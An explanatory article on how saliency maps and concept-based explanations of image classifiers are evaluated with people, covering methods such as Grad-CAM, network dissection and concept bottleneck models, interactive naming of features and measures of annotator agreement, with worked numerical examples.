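# Human evaluation of saliency and concept explanations for image classifiers

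## What are saliency maps and concept explanations, and what should a person gain from them?

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "woodpecker". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for an answer directly off those numbers. Researchers have built two broad kinds of tool to explain the answers. One kind colours the parts of the image that mattered to an answer. The other extracts quantities that the network computes on the way to the answer, which people then try to name. It is not obvious what a person should gain from either kind of explanation.

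### One prediction, three explanations

A small hypothetical bird classifier computes four features just before its final step. A feature is a quantity inside the classifier that varies from image to image. It can be a single neuron, a channel (a grid of neurons that apply one filter to every part of the image) or a learned direction (a fixed mixture of many neurons). A feature's value on a given image is its activation. To score a class, the classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the class with the highest score.

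Suppose the photograph shows a woodpecker on a tree trunk, with a little snow in one corner. The only other likely class is "redpoll", a small finch that also has a red crown.

| Feature | Activation | Weight for "woodpecker" | Contribution | Weight for "redpoll" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
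| 4 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Score | | | 3.4 | | 2.5 |

The output is "woodpecker", by 3.4 to 2.5. Using only four features is a fairly realistic simplification. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) used a real bird network in which a small add-on network had condensed 4,096 late-layer features to five per class, with almost no loss of accuracy.

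One way to explain a classifier's answer is a saliency map, a heatmap over the image that shows which regions mattered to a prediction or to a single feature. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced a widely used method in *Grad-CAM*. Their networks keep a coarse grid of values for each feature, 14 by 14 squares in the older designs, and each square covers a patch of the image. For each grid, the method measures how much the class score would change if each value rose slightly, and uses the average change as the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids square by square and sets every negative total to zero.

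Suppose each activation in the bird classifier is the average of its grid. The Grad-CAM weights are then proportional to the class weights in the table. If feature 1 is 8 on a square over the bird's head and the other features are 0, the heat there is 2.0 × 8 = 16. On a snowy square, only feature 4 is active, say at 3, so the total is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. The map therefore highlights the head but not the snow, even though the snow counted against "woodpecker".

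A glowing head also leaves open what it was about the head that mattered. It could be the colour, the bill or the eye. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add that a map covers one picture only, so anyone who wants to know how the classifier treats woodpeckers in general has to go through many maps and generalise by eye. (In their own 50-person test, maps conveyed which of two concepts mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.)

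A second explanation of the same answer leaves the feature unnamed. It shows "feature 1, contribution +1.8" next to the dozen photographs on which feature 1 is most active. The viewer sees woodpeckers, redpolls and perhaps a cardinal, and has to work out what they share.

The last kind, the concept explanation, uses words. It explains a prediction or a class as a list of weighted concepts, which are visual properties that people recognise and can name, such as "red crown" or "snow". An explanation of the prediction "woodpecker" for the photograph above might list +1.8 red crown, +0.9 barred back, +0.8 tree trunk and −0.1 snow. Real explanations are often longer and stranger. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes one for the scene class "bedroom" with 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 bed, −1.5 coffee-table and +1.3 sky.

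### Where the words come from

A person has to supply the words "red crown", because nothing in the network is labelled with them. It matters whether the person does this before or after looking at what the classifier computes.

Several well-known methods start from a fixed list. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a large set of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. Such a set, used to find out what features respond to, is a probe dataset. For each feature the method keeps only the image positions where activation is in its top 0.5%, and compares that area with the area people marked for each concept. The score is the shared area divided by the combined area:

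IoU = |feature area ∩ concept area| / |feature area ∪ concept area|

The feature gets the name of the best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because if the feature and the concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of only 8 pixels gives a score of 8/192, or about 0.042.

A feature that responds to something missing from the list gets either no name or the nearest one available. The procedure named one feature "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". The names also depend heavily on the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 neurons of one network twice, using two different probe datasets, and 60 of them received very different names. One neuron was named "pool-table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

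Concept activation vectors, a method from Kim and colleagues, let the user choose the concept. To test for snow, the user collects pictures of snow (30 per concept were enough in one of their tests) and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The method then shifts the network's activations slightly in that direction, checks whether the class score rises, and reports the share of the class's images for which it does. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so the method repeats the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discards concepts whose results are inconsistent.

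Concept bottleneck models go furthest because they build named concepts into the network itself. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict 112 bird attributes first, and then to compute the species from those predictions alone through a single linear layer. A user can change the prediction for "red crown" by hand and see how the predicted species changes. Their best version misclassified 19.9% of test birds, slightly more than the 17.5% for an ordinary network.

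The opposite approach extracts features first and asks people to name them afterwards. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) gives two reasons for extracting features without human terms. People and networks may not reason alike, so human terms could mislead, and a network may have found a useful feature that people have no word for yet. However, some features extracted this way are hard to name. The paper shows one, from a classifier of downy woodpeckers, that marks the red spot on the head in males but a different area in females, so the name "red spot" would be correct only for males.

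### Naming, truth and prediction

Annotation means attaching a label to a feature or to the image regions it highlights. Discussions of annotated features tend to treat three questions as one: whether people can recognise and name the feature, whether the name describes it accurately, and whether the name helps a person predict what the classifier will do.

Two measures summarise how well people can name activations from pictures. Coverage is the share of important activations (or of whole explanations) that annotators manage to name. Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which different people group and name the same activations alike. Both can be high even when the name is wrong. For example, five people may all write "red crown" under a dozen photographs of red-crowned birds when the feature responds to any red patch near the top of the frame and would respond just as strongly to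 a berry.

Training a network on named concepts does not ensure that the names describe what it detects, either. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels, by majority vote, to clean up noisy annotations. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these species-level labels match the labels for the individual photograph on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A network trained on the species-level labels can therefore score well on "wing colour" by recognising the species from its head, without using the wing.

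Their audit suggests that this happens. For the audit, they built a model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the image, so that they could trace every score to its source. Under species-level labels, the score peaked near the correct part 80% of the time for head concepts but 18% of the time for body concepts, and scores for wing, body and tail concepts mostly came from the head. Nobody would deploy this model, but they also tested a common relative of the bottleneck model, the concept embedding model, by blurring the body part that a concept names. The concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, while the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

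Now suppose all is well on both counts. Annotators agree that feature 1 of the invented classifier is "red crown", and careful checks confirm that it responds to red crowns and to nothing else. A person learns from several explanations that red crown is the largest reason for "woodpecker". She then gets a new photograph, of a woodpecker on a snowy branch with its back half turned away, and has to predict what the classifier will output. The activations are 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and the scores are:

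- woodpecker: 1.8 + 0.45 + 0.4 − 0.35 = 2.3
- redpoll: 1.8 + 0 + 0.2 + 1.05 = 3.05

She sees the red crown and predicts "woodpecker", but the classifier outputs "redpoll". People could name the feature, and the name was true, but it didn't help her predict the classifier's output. The red crown adds 1.8 to the scores for both classes, so the snow determines which score is higher. If somebody had also named feature 4 and given its weight for both classes, she might have predicted correctly. The example shows only that this name didn't help on these photographs, not that naming features is unhelpful in general.

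An explanation also adds little when the classifier is nearly always right and the person knows birds well, because she can predict its output by identifying the bird herself. Li warns that user studies can mistake correct predictions of this kind for an understanding of the classifier.

An explanation can also be wrong about what the classifier uses and still predict its output. For example, a feature that annotators call "barred back" but that responds to the head may predict the output well, as long as every photograph includes the whole bird.

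### Faithfulness, simulatability and how to test them

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier computes, and it includes whether a concept's name is correct. A common test for saliency maps deletes the pixels the map ranks highest and measures how far the class score drops. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out that such tests have to replace the deleted pixels with something, and the choice favours methods that use the same replacement internally. They also note that a person's agreement with an explanation is no evidence that it reflects the model. Faithfulness is not enough by itself, because a printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful but useless to a reader.

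Simulatability is how well a person can predict the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the snowy photograph above, "redpoll" is the wrong bird and the right prediction. Colin and colleagues motivate the idea with linear classifiers, which people regard as understandable because they can work out in advance what such a model will do. Their measure compares people who studied K examples with explanations to people who studied the same examples without them:

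utility = (share of new outputs predicted after training with explanations) / (share predicted after training without)

If the two groups reach 72% and 60%, the utility is 1.2. Participants don't see the explanations during the test, because one like "Woodpecker, because of the red crown" would give away the answer. *WeNLEX* (2026) applies the same idea to a chest X-ray classifier, but the observer trying to reproduce its output is another AI model.

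Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify evaluations by how closely they match real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on their real task, such as birdwatchers using the classifier in the field. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people but simplifies the task. One of the paper's examples is predicting the classifier's output on a set of photographs. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a proxy, such as the overlap score in network dissection or the drop after deleting pixels. This costs less than testing people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once tests with people have already validated the kind of explanation in question.

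Users want more from explanations than the ability to predict a classifier's output. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds. The users hoped explanations would help them judge when to trust the app, get better at identifying birds themselves, take photographs the app could handle, and send useful feedback to its developers. They preferred explanations that point to parts of the bird, which resembled their own way of reasoning. But the researchers had no access to Merlin's models and showed mock-ups instead, so we can't infer from this preference whether such explanations are faithful to the model.

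Getting better at the task is a separate outcome from predicting the classifier's output, and there is also little evidence on it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing evidence for concept-based explanations as very limited. Its own two studies, with 705 participants in all, found benefits only under certain conditions. Trust is a poor substitute for either outcome. Li reports that in many of his group's user studies, simple heatmaps raised people's trust in the network, but people predicted its output no better and sometimes worse.

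## How do people label the features a classifier uses?

A late layer of a bird classifier can hold thousands of neurons. In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) mention an earlier project that asked people to name thousands of neurons one by one, and they doubt that this approach can produce a concise explanation. Their group at Oregon State University first compressed the layer to a few features. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, from the same group, then showed five people saliency maps of those features and let them choose the names. Later studies tried to make labelling cheaper by hiring crowds or by fixing the list of names in advance.

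### From 4,096 features to five

An explanation network, or XNN, is a small network that researchers attach to one layer of a trained classifier without changing the classifier. It compresses the layer's 4,096 values for an image into five features and computes the score for one class as a weighted sum of those five. Each class has its own XNN.

Training adjusts the XNN to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. Apart from some terms that only keep the XNN's own weights small, the loss is:

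loss = F + β·R + η·O

- F (faithfulness) is the average of (XNN score − classifier score)² over the training images.
- R (reconstruction) is the average of log(1 + q·Qₖ) over the layer's neurons. Qₖ is the average squared error when the XNN tries to rebuild neuron k's value from the five features.
- O (overlap) is the average of cos² over all pairs of features, where the cosine measures how closely two features' activations match in proportion across the images.

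The constants β and η set how much R and O count, and q sets the shape of the penalty in R.

Without F, the five features might explain a different classifier from the one people asked about. F worked in the naming study. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues replaced the classifier's scores with the XNN's, accuracy stayed the same for 11 of their 12 bird species, and one more photograph of the other species was classified correctly.

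But F alone allows a useless solution in which one feature copies the classifier's score, which would be perfectly faithful and explain nothing. R rules this out because one score doesn't hold enough information to rebuild 4,096 values. A perfect rebuild would also be bad, because the five features would fill up with information unrelated to the class. The logarithm addresses this by making the penalty grow more slowly as a neuron's error grows. With q = 1, raising the error from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.01. Training can therefore leave some neurons poorly rebuilt and concentrate on the rest.

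Qi and colleagues call this "sparse" reconstruction, meaning that the XNN rebuilds only some of the neurons. In a conventional sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations using features from a large dictionary, "sparse" means that only a few features are active at a time.

The penalty O keeps several of the five features from showing the same thing. It is highest when two features always rise and fall in proportion, which gives them a cosine of 1. Two features that are never active on the same image have a cosine of 0.

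The result is still only numbers and maps, and the researchers described the mapped areas themselves. For one photograph of a European goldfinch, one feature contributed 63.1 to the score, with a map over the golden feathers, and another contributed 15.2, with a map over the red forehead.

### When one feature covers two properties

Nothing in the loss refers to what a person would recognise as one thing. The downy woodpecker feature from the previous section, for example, combines the males' red spot with something else. Li explains how training can arrive at such a feature, and a small example shows the reasoning. Suppose there are three photographs of males and three of females. The red spot is enough to identify a male, and some other property is enough to identify a female. The XNN could handle this in two ways:

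| | Activation on males | Activation on females |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features: red spot | 1 | 0 |
| Separate features: other property | 0 | 1 |
| One merged feature | 1 | 1 |

If every feature has a weight of 10, all six photographs score 10 whether the features are separate or merged, so F is the same. O doesn't penalize merging either, because the separate features have a cosine of 0 and the merged feature has no counterpart to overlap with. Only R could favour the separate features, but R allows the XNN to leave out the neurons that distinguish males from females. Merging also frees one of the five places for another feature.

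Li reports that such mergers turned up in many of the group's experiments, and he suspects the difficulty is fundamental. Single neurons in ordinary classifiers can also respond to several unrelated properties, which stores information efficiently but makes the neurons hard to explain. A better loss would reward each feature for showing what people see as one thing. But nobody had a good automatic measure of that, because two images can be close in pixels or in the network's activations without looking alike to a person, so the group asked people to do the sorting.

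### Sorting and naming the maps

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues' procedure, which they call interactive naming, first selects the activations that a person will examine. For each photograph, it takes the features that add to the score of the bird's species and keeps the smallest set that supplies at least 90% of the positive total. In the invented woodpecker photograph from the previous section, the positive contributions were 1.8, 0.9 and 0.8, which total 3.5, so the threshold is 3.15. The two largest add up to only 2.7, so all three features are kept.

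Snow drops out because its contribution is negative (−0.1), as does any other feature that counts against the species. This omission matters more for the photograph that the invented classifier misclassified as a redpoll. Snow was the deciding feature there, but a person labelling features for woodpeckers would never have seen it, because its contribution to "woodpecker" was negative.

Next, an algorithm called Excitation Backprop traces each remaining activation back to the pixels and draws a saliency map. The interface then shows an annotator all the maps for one species together. It doesn't show which feature each map came from, so the annotator can separate the red spots of male woodpeckers from whatever the same feature marks in females. The researchers showed many maps at once because a single map is often hard to label, and earlier work on image labelling had found that people work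 faster and more consistently when they can compare images.

The annotator drags maps into groups and names the groups. She can move maps, merge groups, discard maps that look like noise, and leave others where they are. The researchers asked annotators not to create a group for only one or two images. Some did anyway, and the researchers deleted those groups. The annotators didn't have to recognise the species.

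An explanation of a photograph is the set of names on its maps, such as "eye, closed wing". The names belong to individual maps rather than to features, which avoids the woodpecker problem, but a new photograph's maps have no names until somebody sorts them too.

### How much could the annotators name?

The 12 species had 44 to 60 photographs each, 691 in all, and these produced 1,502 important activations. The average number of important activations per photograph ranged from 1.2 for the northern fulmar to 2.9 for the green jay.

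For most species, annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the important activations unnamed. Pooling all five annotators' labels helped little, because they mostly skipped the same maps. The vast majority of photographs had at least one named activation, but for most annotators, fewer than half of the photographs had every important activation named.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues attribute the low complete coverage to one activation dominating, with the others too weak to produce a recognisable map. But much the same result would occur if each activation had an independent 70% chance of being named. A photograph with two activations would then be fully named 49% of the time and at least partly named 91% of the time. When explanations have several parts, complete coverage therefore understates how often each part is named, and partial coverage overstates it.

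Some unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the image, or a patch of background with no clear meaning. Others made sense to the annotator, but there were too few similar maps to form a group, which a larger set of photographs might fix. The researchers regard the first kind as useful warnings about the classifier, but the maps themselves could equally be at fault. Li reports that, while working on the XNN, the group noticed that Excitation Backprop was not always reliable. Other researchers later pointed out that methods in this family tend to highlight strong edges whether or not the classification depends on them.

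### Do the names line up with the features?

The study also measured how well the annotators' groups matched the XNN's features, using a score called purity. It runs in two directions. Suppose an annotator has named ten maps, which come from two features:

| Name | Maps from feature A | Maps from feature B |
|---|---|---|
| eye | 4 | 0 |
| beak | 2 | 1 |
| wing | 0 | 3 |

Concept-to-feature purity measures how consistently people use each name for a single feature. It is the number of maps from each name's most common feature, summed across names and divided by the total number of named maps, which gives (4 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 0.9. Feature-to-concept purity measures how consistently people give each feature a single name. Feature A's most common name is "eye", with 4 maps, and feature B's is "wing", with 3, which gives (4 + 3) / 10 = 0.7.

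In the study, concept-to-feature purity averaged 0.71 over the 12 species, from 0.59 for the common tern to 0.90 for the northern fulmar. Feature-to-concept purity averaged 0.57, from 0.37 for the common tern to 0.77 for the red-winged blackbird. (The paper prints lower overall averages, around 0.66 and 0.52. They match what one gets by dividing the sum for the 12 species by 13.)

So people usually used a name for only one feature, but they often gave the same feature several names. It is hard to judge the XNN from these purity scores without knowing the lowest possible score, which the paper does not report. In the example above, feature A supplies 6 of the 10 maps, so concept-to-feature purity could not fall below 0.6 however people grouped them. For the northern fulmar, 60 photographs produced 73 maps. If one feature was important in every photograph, it supplied 82% of the maps, and a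 score of 0.90 is then only a little above the minimum.

Feature-to-concept purity, which measures the other direction, has a similar weakness. An annotator who put every map into a single group called "bird" would score a perfect 1.0. One who separated "open wing" from "closed wing" would score lower, even if the feature responded only to wings. Each photograph also had only two or three important features and usually more names than that, so some features were bound to have several names. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the XNN merged two properties, as it did with the woodpecker, or the annotator drew finer distinctions.

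Blurry maps may also have lowered the scores. Li describes an automatic check on the same bird photographs, in which the average XNN feature covered about 7 of the 15 marked body parts. Critics thought this was far too many. The number is high partly because 6 of the parts are close together on the head, where a smoothed map easily spills from one to the next.

### What a class summary tells a user

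Once the maps have names, it is easy to count how often each explanation occurs within a species. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues published such summaries for four species, all from one annotator's names:

| Species | Photographs | Most common explanations | Nothing named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-capped vireo | 51 | eye 88%, head 6% | 2% |
| Green jay | 57 | throat and forehead 65%, throat 18% | 9% |
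| Laysan albatross | 60 | eye and closed wing 57%, closed wing 10% | 10% |
| Crested auklet | 44 | crown 25%, beak and wing 25%, wing 25% | 5% |

A user who sees "eye" for 45 of 51 vireo photographs might worry that the classifier is fragile and would fail on any vireo with its head turned away. An expert might instead decide that the eye is a good clue. The paper offers both readings, and the second has some support because black-capped vireos have conspicuous white "spectacles". The summary alone doesn't show which reading is right. "Eye" could mean the spectacles, the dark pupil or the whole side of the head, and Excitation Backprop tends to highlight small, high-contrast spots like eyes anyway.

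The published summaries contain no mixed entries such as "eye and something unnamed", although partly named photographs were common in the study. The researchers seem to have left out the unnamed maps. If so, some of the 88% may have a second important region that the annotator couldn't name. The summaries also include photographs that the classifier got wrong. It identified 52 of the 60 albatrosses, so eight entries in the albatross summary list evidence for an answer it didn't give.

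The researchers suggest that summaries like these can build trust and expose flaws, but they didn't test either claim on users. They measured coverage, purity and agreement between annotators (on average, 78% of the maps that two people had both named fell into matching groups). Nobody in the study predicted what the classifier would do with a new photograph, with or without the names. In other work, the group tested XNN maps on people, but the task was to tell similar seagulls apart.

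Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2021) followed up with a user study on two visual recognition tasks in *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition*. They report in the abstract that participants needed only a few concepts to explain the classifier's decisions, and that the concepts and the summaries built from them agreed to a significant degree between participants. These findings are again about naming, and the abstract mentions no test of prediction.

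### Hiring a crowd

Five people can manage to sort 1,502 maps, but the effort grows with every class. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) at Delft University of Technology divided the work among paid crowd workers and combined their answers statistically. Their method starts from a saliency map for the whole prediction, so it never deals with individual features. A worker draws boxes around the things in the highlighted areas and describes each with a noun and adjectives, for example "hair" with "black" and "short". Three workers label each batch of ten images, and a batch took them 28 minutes on average.

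Workers answer in their own words, so software corrects the spelling and then merges words with similar meanings, such as "belly" and "stomach". The software ignores context, so it grouped a lobster's "antenna" with words for network equipment. The result is a table with a row for each image and a column for each word.

The method then computes how strongly each word goes with each predicted class, using Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Suppose a classifier labels 100 images "ambulance" and 100 "van", and workers wrote "stripe" on 60 of the ambulances and 10 of the vans. Then:

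V = (60 × 90 − 40 × 10) / √(70 × 130 × 100 × 100) ≈ 0.52

"Stripe" was the strongest word for one of the vehicle classifiers in the study, at 0.50. The table also covers combinations. For example, stripes without a flashing light were associated with "van".

A correlation of this kind doesn't show that the classifier uses the property. To test their method, Balayn and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures with planted clues. In one set of street photographs, they stamped a date on pictures of one sex and a date and time on pictures of the other. "Hour" and "minute" ranked highest, with a V of 0.93. In another set, all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away, and the strongest words were about hair for women and about necks and cheeks for men. The method recovered every stamped clue. It also picked up "coat" in one set, with a V of 0.19, because coats were next to the stamped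 text. The researchers suggest ignoring words with a V below 0.2, which would exclude "coat".

These are better checks than anything in the naming study, since there was a right answer to find. But the researchers did the labelling themselves, knowing what they had planted. Crowd workers did less well on the fish task, where a classifier had learned to rely partly on backgrounds. Measured against the researchers' labels at the finest level of detail, 48% of the crowd's significant concepts were correct, and the crowd found 61% of those it should have found. Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the scoring. A worker who wrote "oyster" where the researchers had written "shellfish" could count as wrong, and some workers were more precise than the researchers, writing "dorsal fin" or "caudal fin" instead of "fin". This is plausible, but it means the concepts counted as wrong include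 both real mistakes and differences in wording, in unknown proportions.

With labels for 300 images, the method recovered nearly all the concepts with a V above 0.2 that were found with a reference set of 400 images. For concepts with a V above 0.4, 100 images were enough. However, the tasks had only two or three classes, and a classifier for 200 bird species would need many more labeled images.

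The Delft group also compared their words with the output of ACE, an automatic method that cuts images into patches, groups similar patches and leaves the user to work out what each group shows. Many groups were hard to name. One contained grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark's belly, so it could have stood for the colour or the animal. The researchers judged for themselves which method was more informative and didn't ask any users to predict a classifier's output.

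### Labelling a few images and copying the names

In 2021 the Delft group considered automatic labelling but rejected it because the segmentation software they tried treated an entire ambulance as one object and labelled it a bus. Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) automated most of the work in *Beyond Local Explanations* by starting from a fixed list of parts. The list for birds includes head, wings, tail, beak, eye, foot and chest, and the list for cars includes door, headlight, wheel and bumper. Both lists have "background" for everything else. Tadepalli was also an author of the naming studies.

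People outline these parts on 15% of the images in each class, or about nine photographs per bird species. For every other image, software finds the most similar labelled image, cuts the new image into 60 patches of similar colour, and gives each patch the name of the labelled part it matches in appearance and position. Vasu and colleagues don't report how often this gives a patch the wrong name, such as "chest" for part of a wing.

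The method explains each image by searching for the smallest sets of named parts that keep the classifier's score at 95% or more of its original value when everything else is blurred. An image can have several such sets. The method then builds a summary of the class by repeatedly choosing the set that accounts for the most images still unexplained.

This procedure changes the image and measures the effect, which gives stronger evidence than a word count over saliency maps that the named parts matter to the classifier. It also handles new photographs without another round of human sorting. However, annotators can't name features freely. If the classifier relies on a white ring around the eye, the best available name is "eye", and a clue in the surroundings can only be called "background".

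For a ResNet-101, one of three standard classifiers they tested, the summaries accounted for 99.3% of new images on a set of car photographs, 59.2% on birds and 53.5% on indoor and outdoor scenes. Each percentage is the share of new images for which a set of parts from the summary is sufficient. This differs from coverage in the naming study, because every region here has a name by construction. The figure is high for cars partly because they are rigid and their parts look similar across photographs. In scenes, the 150 object names cover things that look very different, and a "bed" in one room may share little with a "bed" in another. One set for kitchens, "background, cabinet, wall", accounted for 15% of the training images but only 3% of the new ones.

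Vasu and colleagues did not run a user study either, and they acknowledge that their explanations are limited. An explanation may correctly name the beak as the part a classifier uses to recognise a robin, but the beak's shape is often too complex to describe in words. A summary can therefore cover every image in a class without giving readers a rule for predicting how the classifier will label a new image.

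## Do different people see the same thing in a feature?

A name for a feature is useful to other people only if they would see the same thing in the pictures. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues checked this by comparing how five annotators had grouped the saliency maps of 12 bird species. Because the annotators chose their own groups and names, one could use "wing" for what another split into "open wing" and "closed wing".

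### Comparing two free groupings

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, sort the same 12 maps. Each leaves one map unnamed, but not the same one. They have then both named 10 maps, and at least one of them has named each of the 12. The Jaccard index measures this overlap:

Jaccard index = maps both people named / maps at least one person named = 10/12 ≈ 0.83

The 10 maps that both named fall into these groups:

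| | Ben: "eye" | Ben: "wing" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: "eye" | 4 | 1 |
| Ana: "open wing" | 0 | 3 |
| Ana: "closed wing" | 0 | 2 |

One-to-one matching pairs each group with at most one group on the other side, so that the pairs share as many maps as possible. Here it pairs "eye" with "eye" (4 maps) and "open wing" with "wing" (3 maps), so agreement is 7/10 = 0.7. Ana's "closed wing" is left unmatched, although Ben would probably accept that label.

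A looser matching lets one person's group correspond to several of the other person's groups. Ben's "wing" can now match both of Ana's wing groups, and agreement rises to (4 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.9. Either person can split the other's groups, so Ben could also have divided one of Ana's other groups in the same comparison.

The measures so far don't use the names of the groups. To compare the names, the researchers checked whether the two names in each matched pair of groups meant the same thing, and then whether one at least included the other. They weighted each pair by the number of maps it shared. In the one-to-one matching, "eye" and "eye" are equivalent but "open wing" and "wing" are not, so the exact score is 4/7 ≈ 0.57. Since "wing" includes "open wing", the lenient score is 7/7 = 1.

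### What the five annotators agreed on

These are the study's averages over all pairs of annotators, with the species that scored lowest and highest:

| Measure | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of what was named (Jaccard) | 0.79 | 0.70, black tern | 0.86, green jay |
| One-to-one matching | 0.78 | 0.69, mallard and common tern | 0.96, red-winged blackbird |
| Looser matching | 0.91 | 0.85, common and elegant tern | 0.98, red-winged blackbird |
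| Equivalent names | 0.57 | 0.30, green-tailed towhee | 0.98, red-winged blackbird |
| One name may include the other | 0.98 | 0.88, black-capped vireo | 1.00, several species |

(The two rows about names use the one-to-one matching.)

People mostly agreed about which maps to name: most often all five annotators named a map, and next most often none of them did.

They agreed much less about the words. The score of 0.57 slightly overstates their agreement, because it counts only maps that the matching had already paired up. Multiplying the two scores for each species and averaging the results gives about a 45% chance that a map two people had both named was in matching groups with equivalent names.

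The jump from 0.57 to 0.98 suggests that people mostly differed in how finely they described the same thing. A shared vocabulary could therefore list "open wing" and "closed wing" under "wing" to translate between annotators, but only from the specific name to the general one, since nobody can recover "open wing" from "wing". The lost detail can matter, because a user should expect trouble when a leaf hides the bird's eye if the feature is named "eye", but perhaps not if it is named "head". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues conclude that the exact meanings of the words are not consistent enough to trust, though whether one name includes another is more reliable.

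The lenient rule accepts even "wing" and "wing and eye" as compatible, although the two annotators disagree about whether the eye belongs to the concept. The researchers suggest that some such differences arise because one person names only the brightest spot on a map, while another includes the fainter areas. Clearer instructions could fix that. Other pairs of names were plainly incompatible, such as "tail" and "wing", or included a name too vague to compare, such as "multiple parts captured".

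### How much agreement would chance produce?

Two people who sort maps at random will still agree on many of them, because their groups are paired afterward in whichever way gives the most agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben each randomly split the same 10 maps into two groups of five. If their first groups have k maps in common, one way of pairing the groups gives 2k shared maps and the other gives 10 − 2k. Their agreement is the larger of the two numbers.

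There are 252 equally likely ways for Ben to draw his first group. Of these, 200 lead to agreement on 6 maps, 50 to agreement on 8, and 2 to agreement on all 10:

(200 × 6 + 50 × 8 + 2 × 10) / 252 ≈ 6.4 maps

Random sorting therefore scores 0.64 on average and can't score below 0.6. Chance agreement falls when there are more groups of similar size and rises when one group dominates.

The study did not correct agreement for chance, but its published class summaries for one annotator allow a rough estimate for two species. For the black-capped vireo, "eye" covers about 90% of the maps that annotator named, "head" 6% and "wing" 4% (counting each name once per photograph). Two people sorting maps at random into groups of these sizes would agree on about 0.90² + 0.06² + 0.04² ≈ 0.82 of them. The observed agreement was 0.86. For the crested auklet, the annotator's maps are spread over "wing", "beak",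 "crown", "neck" and "feet", so two people sorting at random would agree on only about a third. The observed agreement was 0.82.

A common correction asks how much of the room above chance people actually used:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives about 0.2 for the vireo and 0.7 for the auklet, although the uncorrected scores put the vireo slightly ahead. The estimates are rough because they assume that everyone's groups were the same sizes as this one annotator's. That can't be quite true for the vireo, because two people who each put 90% of the maps in the same group would agree on at least 80% of them, and one pair of annotators agreed on just 67%. Still, a score of 0.78 clearly can't be interpreted the same way for every species.

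The looser matching has an even higher minimum score. It can always match one person's largest group to all of the other person's groups, so the score is never below the largest group's share of the maps. For the vireo, this minimum would be about 0.90, and the observed score was 0.95.

The overlap score is better evidence of agreement. Annotators named roughly 70% of the maps. If two people each picked 70% at random, both would name 49% and at least one would name 91%, for a Jaccard index of 0.54. The observed index of 0.79 is well above that, so the annotators did tend to find the same maps nameable.

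### Spotting the intruder

Letting people name a concept in their own words produces rich answers that are hard to score. Many later studies instead show people several images that activate one concept, along with one image from outside that group, and ask which is the odd one out. This task has a right answer, and a random guess among five images is correct 20% of the time.

Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, gave this test to 30 people. The concepts came from ACE, the automatic method whose groups of image patches the Delft researchers later found hard to name. Participants found the intruder 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. These results are consistent with the Delft group's experience, because people can spot an image that looks different without knowing what the others have in common.

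The difficulty of the test depends on where the intruder comes from. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) took all five image crops from a single class, so participants couldn't find the intruder by noticing, say, a car among birds. Experts were right 70% of the time and non-experts 61%. If people either saw the theme or guessed at random, non-experts saw it in about half of the questions, because 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61. The concepts came from a different method than Ghorbani's, so the harder intruders may not explain the whole drop from 99%.

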